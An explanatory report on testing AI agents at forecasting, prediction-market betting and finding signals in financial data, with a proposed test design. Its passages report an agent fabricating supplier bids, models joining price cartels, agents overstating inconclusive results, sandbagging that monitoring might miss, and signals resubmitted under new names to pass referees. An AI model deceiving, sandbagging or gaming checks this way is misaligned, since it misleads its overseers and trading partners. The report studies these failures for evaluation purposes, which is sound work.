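These counts assume independent questions. Ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated events, and the same problem affects several trading accounts run over the same fortnight. A model will also agree with the market on many questions, and those add nothing to the comparison. A tournament with 99 questions can therefore detect a large gap between forecasters, but is unlikely to reveal a moderate edge over a market.

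### Search results that contain the answer

Live questions take time to resolve, so developers also test agents on past questions. The training cutoff limits what the model can remember, but an agent with a search tool can still find the answer. Xu and colleagues call it parametric leakage when the answer comes from the training data, and feature leakage when it comes from information the agent receives.

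A date filter on the search engine does not fully prevent later information from reaching the agent. Suppose a past question asks whether a minister will resign by June, and the agent is allowed to read only pages from before April. An article first published in March may have a later correction that calls her the former minister. An old page can also display current headlines beside the article. Even if the pages contain no later text, the search engine may rank articles about her possible resignation higher because many people looked for them after she resigned.

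A few leaked answers can distort a comparison. If an agent has an average Brier score of 0.100 and finds leaked answers to 5% of the questions, its score falls to about 0.095. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* measured an improvement of 0.015 between leading models released or tested a year apart, so the leaks would look like four months of progress.

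The safer method is to save copies of the pages before the outcome is known and let the agent search only those copies. According to Hindustan Times, forecasting start-ups give their bots snapshots of past data, change the instructions and run the same questions again. The snapshots prevent leaks if they are complete and correctly dated, but reusing the questions creates the holdout problem described earlier, so only new questions can measure the improved system's accuracy.

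### Fees and execution on prediction markets

An agent with better probabilities than the market must still trade at a price that leaves a profit. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replay recorded orders and trades from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Their simulator charges fees for each contract of

$$0.07 \times P(1-P) \quad\text{or}\quad 0.0175 \times P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the price in dollars. The higher fee applies to a taker, who accepts an offer already in the market. The lower one applies to a maker, who posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it.

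At a price of 60 cents, a taker pays a fee of 1.68 cents per contract and a maker pays 0.42 cents. If the true chance is 70%, a taker expects to earn 8.3 cents per contract. If it is 61%, a taker loses 0.7 cents on average, while a maker would earn 0.6 cents. But a maker's order may not fill, and it is more likely to fill when another trader has just read bad news. The simulator places each maker's order in a queue behind existing ones, which is more realistic than assuming every order fills. It does not model delays or how other traders would respond to the agent.

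Arora and Malpani tested three agents on four events in January 2026: a bitcoin price, a New York temperature, and two American football markets. Each agent started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes. The language model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The trading rule, Bollinger Bands, buys when the price falls unusually far below its recent average and sells when the price rises unusually far above that average.

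| Agent | Profit or loss | Contracts | Profit or loss per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger Bands | +$66.68 | 714 | +9.3 cents |
| Random trades | −$5.13 | 83 | −6.2 cents |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |

The language model lost about as much per contract as the random trader. Its total loss was larger because it traded 25 times as many contracts, although its instructions included a warning that fees were high and a rule to trade only with a clear edge. Fees account for at most about $36 of the loss, since they never exceed 1.75 cents per contract and the agent traded 2,077 contracts. Most of the rest came from contracts that settled against the agent.

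Four events are too few to rank the agents, and the trading rule made $64.10 of its profit on the bitcoin event alone. The language model received only prices, its positions and its cash, with no news or weather data. The test therefore shows how a small model traded with little basis for an edge, and provides little evidence of how a current agent that researches each event would perform.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that University of Chicago researchers launched in 2025, scores models on the accuracy of their forecasts and the return from bets based on them. Like the prediction-market part of LiveTradeBench, it can show whether more accurate probabilities lead to higher returns.

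### Reported profits

Some developers of forecasting agents report profits from betting real money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and early September 2026, by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. Luck could easily explain a gain of this size. If the company had placed 100 independent bets of $1,000 at even odds with no skill, its profit would have had a standard deviation of $10,000, which is more than the $6,000 it gained.

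A developer behind Preseen reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. At fair odds, a bettor without skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money by that much, and fees lower that chance. This is much stronger evidence of an edge than FutureSearch's gain, but the account became known because of its success. If a million people had each tried to turn $35 into that sum with bold bets, up to about 18 would have succeeded by luck. A full list of the trades would show whether the profit came from many separate events or a few large bets, and how many of the decisions the AI made.

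An agent can also lose the value of good forecasts by betting badly. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for auditing agents, followed 56 agents as they bet on 103 football World Cup matches through Polymarket. It calculates that 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. The calculation uses the same forecasts and starting money, so it suggests that many of the agents would have gained from a fixed staking rule. In 24% of the bets, the agent bet against the outcome that its own reasoning favoured most, although such a bet can be sensible if the odds are high enough.

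## What market and forecasting tests can say about autonomous capability

Market and forecasting results also bear on an agent's autonomous capability, its ability to carry out a long, open-ended task without a person directing it. On their own they are weak evidence, because a profit or loss depends on both the agent's ability and whether the market offered an edge. Testers can remove that uncertainty with planted signals, which are patterns of known strength added to the data. In the most detailed test of this kind, four agents reported a pattern in 16% to 44% of the datasets that contained none.

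### Why markets make attractive tests

A market test can be scored without a judge, because once the bets are placed, the odds and match results determine the bettor's final bankroll. But experts often disagree about the quality of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and repeated the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

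The work is also long and the feedback noisy. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *KellyBench*, General Reasoning's paper on its football test, that most popular benchmarks set well-specified tasks in environments that do not change. But teams change during a betting season. Because the matches resemble one another, a mistake such as overconfidence about long shots can affect the score many times. Questions in forecasting contests are mostly unrelated, so the same mistake is harder to detect there.

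In a live test, the agent cannot have memorised the answers, and competition keeps the task hard. Market prices adjust to what traders learn, which makes known patterns harder to exploit, whereas a fixed set of exam questions becomes useless once every model can answer them.

### What a profit or loss leaves open

An agent may fail to beat the market because there was nothing to find, a possibility that Wang's benchmark leaves open.

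Even on withheld data, a profit may not show that an agent has found an exploitable pattern. In Gençay's tests on 39 exchange-traded funds, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the nine-year final test, while the strategy that the language model had discovered lost 21%.

Competition also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Koijen and Levy point out that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which may erode the patterns a system has learned. If every trader switched to a better model, profits could stay at zero even though every agent had improved. A tester can partly correct for this by entering an older model in every live round and measuring the new model's lead over it. Replaying a past season would keep the difficulty constant, but newer models may have learned its outcomes in training.

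### Planting a signal in synthetic returns

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 days of prices and volumes for 500 imaginary stocks. The tester then computes a hidden score $s_{i,t}$ for each stock $i$ and day $t$. The score might be high, for example, when trading volume has fallen for three days while the daily price range has widened. After scaling the scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the tester sets the next day's return to

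$$r_{i,t+1} = \sigma\left(\rho\,s_{i,t} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_{i,t+1}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of one, and $\rho$ is the signal's information coefficient. With a volatility of 2% and a coefficient of 0.02, a stock whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected return only 0.04% higher the next day.

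A coefficient of this size is realistic. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) puts the daily average for a good signal at 0.02 to 0.03 across 500 stocks. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) reports 0.011 for the best of four agents that scored stocks on their returns over the next 21 days.

The noise also needs to be realistic. Real stocks move in groups, so the tester adds common shocks that raise the day-to-day standard deviation of the measured coefficient to, say, 0.1. If the noise were independent across stocks, the standard deviation would be only 1/√500, or 0.045, and the signal would be too easy to find. The agent searches the first 500 days, and the tester evaluates its formula on the other 500.

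| Planted information coefficient | Expected t-statistic over 500 days | Chance of passing a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 0.005 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 2% |

If an agent tries 200 independent formulas on the first 500 days, the highest-scoring worthless one should reach a t-statistic of about 2.8 by chance. A signal of 0.01 would usually score below that, so missing it doesn't indicate poor work. An agent that misses a signal of 0.02 has either failed to propose the right formula or failed to recognise it.

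The tester also needs datasets with no signal, and nothing given to the agent may reveal which ones they are. The next table shows a hypothetical agent's results on 100 datasets. A formula counts as right if its scores correlate at 0.7 or higher with the hidden scores.

| | Right formula | Wrong formula | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 datasets with a signal | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 empty datasets | – | 18 | 32 |

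This agent finds 70% of the signals and correctly reports nothing in 64% of the empty datasets. Of its 58 submitted formulas, 23 (40%) are false discoveries. All three percentages are necessary because an agent that always submits a formula could find every signal, and one that never submits would be right about every empty dataset.

The share of false discoveries also depends on what fraction of datasets contain a signal. If only one in ten did, the same agent would be wrong in about 83% of its submissions. A search of real markets is probably closer to that case.

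Where a tester hides a signal can determine which method finds it. *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026) planted signals using the correlations among 100 real factors for Chinese stocks. In one setting, where the signal lay in directions along which the factors varied little, a structured search had a yield of 0.4 and a hybrid search 37.0. A test should therefore include several kinds of pattern. Even then, its results are likely to be optimistic because synthetic markets are cleaner than real ones, as *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) cautions about its own simulations.

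### Results on data with known answers

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors, at most one of which was real. The agents could run code and try models in up to 40 calls. They then had to say whether their model would predict later returns better than the historical average. Liu compared the agents with a conventional regression test that corrects for the number of predictors.

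The strongest planted signal explained 1% of the variance in returns (a correlation of 0.1), so its expected t-statistic over 700 months was about 2.6. In some runs, Liu added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to report success only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for everything it had tried. The table shows how often each agent reported success.

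| | No signal | Strongest signal | No signal, with the 5% rule | Strongest signal, with the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | – | – |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

The three commercial agents reported more of the real signals than the regression test did, but only because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false positives as each agent, none of the three had a clear advantage. The intervals don't rule out an advantage or disadvantage of 20 points or more. The design also favours the test, which examines each predictor directly, and leaves little room for an agent to gain from a more creative model.

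The detection rates may overstate what the agents found. When a signal exists, Liu counts any report of success as a detection, even if the agent chose the wrong predictor.

With the 5% rule, Opus did about as well as an equally strict regression test, which would detect about 39% of the signals. Sol and Terra became too cautious, each detecting far fewer signals than the roughly 25% that a test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect. The agents could evidently apply a stricter standard when told to, but they did not choose one themselves.

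The agents' stated confidence was also too high. When Opus reported success, it estimated on average a 59% chance that its model would beat the historical average over the next 360 months, but the model did so in only 41% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54% and 8%.

Qu and colleagues take the decision away from the agent. A language model proposes signals, and a fixed program called the referee accepts or rejects them using only data from after each proposal. The referee treats evidence as winnings. Each candidate starts with a capital of 1, and every day the referee bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it that the day's information coefficient $X$ will be positive:

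$$W_t = \prod_{s \le t} (1 + \lambda_s X_s)$$

Capital bet on a worthless signal does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however often someone checks. With an ordinary significance test, checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would produce far more false positives.

The capital required to pass rises with the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, the first to pass must reach 4,000. Suppose the referee always bets half the capital on a signal whose daily coefficient averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The capital typically reaches 20 after about 220 trading days and 4,000 after about 610. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, real signals took about 500 days to pass.

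In a synthetic market with planted signals, this strict referee accepted no false signals. Three looser referees, which imitate common practice, accepted 0.26 to 0.85 false signals per proposal. Using the language model changed neither result. With the strict referee, the model also found no more true signals per proposal than a script that tried the types of signal in a fixed order.

On ten years of Chinese stock prices, the language model found more true signals than the script. It may have drawn on general knowledge of which types of signal tend to work, or on prices from those years memorized from its training data. The low error count comes from the strict referee, so measuring an agent's own judgement requires letting the agent decide which signals to accept.

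### From market profits to paying its own way

An agent that earned money reliably could pay for its own computing and continue without its developer's support. Its profit would have to cover its running costs, which a statistically significant edge does not guarantee. If running costs are $C$ a year and the agent earns an annual return $g$ after trading costs, it needs capital of at least $C/g$. For example, if running costs are $2,000 a year, roughly the cost of one KellyBench run, an agent that earns 2% needs at least $100,000.

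An agent also needs reserves to get through bad years. Even with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be excellent, it would earn less than Treasury bills in about one year in six. It also needs access to an account and permission to trade, which the tests supply.

An agent could also earn money without market skill by selling ordinary work, which requires being useful to a customer rather than knowing more than other traders. Tests of running a business are therefore more relevant to whether an agent can earn money. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, an agent manages a simulated vending machine business. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record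 average of $11,182 over a simulated year with competitors.

Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, so its balance partly reflects its willingness to deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. If its better conduct caused the lower profit, its balance would understate its ability to run a business. All these balances are in simulated money, and they do not show that an agent could support itself among real customers and suppliers.

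### From finding signals to doing research

In signal discovery, as in other empirical research, the agent proposes hypotheses, tests them on noisy data and decides whether the evidence is good enough. But the test's designer has already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success. Two studies from 2026 examine how agents perform when less of this is chosen for them.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code of five prominent AI papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method. An agent built on GPT-5 then had to invent a method that beat the older ones left in the code. It had three runs per paper, each with 12 hours and $10 for the language model. It succeeded in 1 of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The 11.5% improvement reported for the successful run is the average of a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% shortfall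 on another.

When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the missing method, it implemented the idea on two of the tasks but still scored below the older methods, so a lack of ideas was not the main obstacle. Extra time and money did not help either.

Kirgis and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and set a more open task. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on the language model. They then asked the unpublished papers' authors to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but these authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of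 the language-model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

GPT-5 thus had trouble carrying out a given idea, while Opus 4.8 carried out the work but judged it poorly. The difference may reflect better models, but the budgets and tasks also differed. Opus 4.8's judgement errors resemble those of the agents in Liu's test, which also overestimated what their data could show. Liu's agents mistook noise for a signal, and Opus 4.8 treated experiments that were too small as evidence against a hypothesis.

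The searches also lack variety. In more than 20 ResearchGym runs on one task, every method followed the same template. Most of the signals that Huang and Fan's agent found in US stocks were also near-copies.

An agent that often reports patterns in data that contains none would probably make the same mistake in other statistical research. Success at finding planted signals is weaker evidence of research ability, because it does not show that the agent can choose a worthwhile question or abandon a failing plan. Neither study tested its agents on markets, so the strength of the connection is unknown.

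### Anthropic's use of business and market tests

Anthropic has reported business tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a blog summary, reports that the model scored $8,017 on Vending-Bench 2 and succeeded on 64.1% of financial tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also covers Vending-Bench.

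By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no test of trading, event forecasting or running a business. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic evaluates risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. For AI research, it uses task-based tests and internal measures of how much its models speed up the work. It concludes that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its researchers.

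A live trading season would be a poor basis for conclusions about autonomous capability, because the same model could pass one year and fail the next by luck. A test with planted signals is repeatable, so it could provide evidence about one part of research ability.

### What pushes a score up or down

The prompt alone can change an agent's conclusion. In a separate experiment, Liu added a sentence to the prompt saying either that earlier research had found a real signal or that success was very unlikely. On the same data, Opus 5.5 reported success in 61% of cases with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the sceptical one, while Terra did so in 87% and 34%. A tester who tells the agent that a pattern exists is therefore partly measuring how readily it accepts the suggestion.

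A weak harness can make an agent look less capable than it is, but a more elaborate one does not always help. In ResearchGym, a tool for running experiments in parallel lowered the average score. In one run, the agent cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because their logs looked empty. More reasoning does not always help either. Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not maximum effort. The tester should tune the setup on separate practice data and then leave it unchanged for the test.

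An agent could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a market test, this would be hard to tell from bad luck, but planted signals make it easier to notice. A signal with an information coefficient of 0.1 has an expected t-statistic of about 22 in the example above, so an agent that writes competent code and still misses it should be investigated. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Opus 5 in internal use, but monitoring could miss a model that hides it well.

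Flaws in a test can raise an agent's score. Liu first generated returns by drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of past values, so some sequences occurred more than once. Some agents' models matched a repeated sequence and used it to predict the next return, which also worked on the withheld data because the repeats occurred there too. Liu therefore based the main results on newly generated random numbers. Qu and colleagues tested a deliberate attack in which the proposer resubmitted rejected signals under new names. The attack got more false signals past two of the looser referees but none past the strict one.

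An agent's own report is another source of error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented results from real numbers that an agent attributes to the wrong experiment in its paper. A reader could easily miss the second kind, since the number appears in the agent's files.

### A test specification

A useful test combines planted signals, masked historical data and live data. The last column below gives the smallest edge at which a correct strategy or forecast would have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

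| Data | The agent's task | Smallest detectable edge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic datasets, half of them empty | Submit a formula or report nothing | Information coefficient of 0.013 in one dataset |
| Masked prices, with ten years withheld | Submit one strategy | Sharpe ratio of 0.9 |
| One year of live trading | Trade that strategy | Sharpe ratio of 2.8 |
| 660 independent live questions | State a probability | 10 points, at a market price of 60% |

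Before the first run, the tester should publish the prompt, harness, budget, trading costs, main score, pass mark and exact model version. The version is needed because a provider can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI supplied Sol and Terra to Liu under undated names, and Terra's detection rate on the same 80 samples was 84% in one batch and 71% in a later one. The tester should specify the required level of evidence in some runs and let the agent choose it in others. Comparing these runs shows what standard the agent sets for itself.

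The harness logs every formula the agent evaluates, including those in temporary scripts, and the tester corrects for the number of formulas evaluated. Scores come from the logs and the submitted code. An automated check can search the logs for altered scoring code or leaked data. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested their check by planting known forms of cheating.

With synthetic data, a new dataset provides more information than another run on the same one. In Liu's test, differences between runs on the same sample accounted for 46% of the variance in Terra's verdicts. At that rate, five runs on each of 20 datasets provide about as much information as single runs on 32 datasets. Real markets have only one history, so the tester needs to run several seeds and should report all of them. The tester can also check whether the agent finds useful signals repeatedly by restarting the whole search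 from several past dates, as *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (Pan, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) proposes.

Every part needs simple baselines run under the same conditions. For the synthetic data, these are a conventional statistical test and a mechanical search with the same number of trials. For trading, they are the index, an equal holding of every stock, and random choices. For forecasts, the baseline is the market price at the same moment. Running an older model on every part shows whether a newer one does better. Xia and colleagues recommend checking, before anyone trades on a signal, that orders can be carried out as fast as the signal changes and that the gain exceeds trading costs.

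If the agent finds nothing, the tester reports the smallest edge that the test could have detected. For example, after one year of live trading, a measured Sharpe ratio near zero is evidence against a true ratio of 3 but is compatible with a true ratio of 1.
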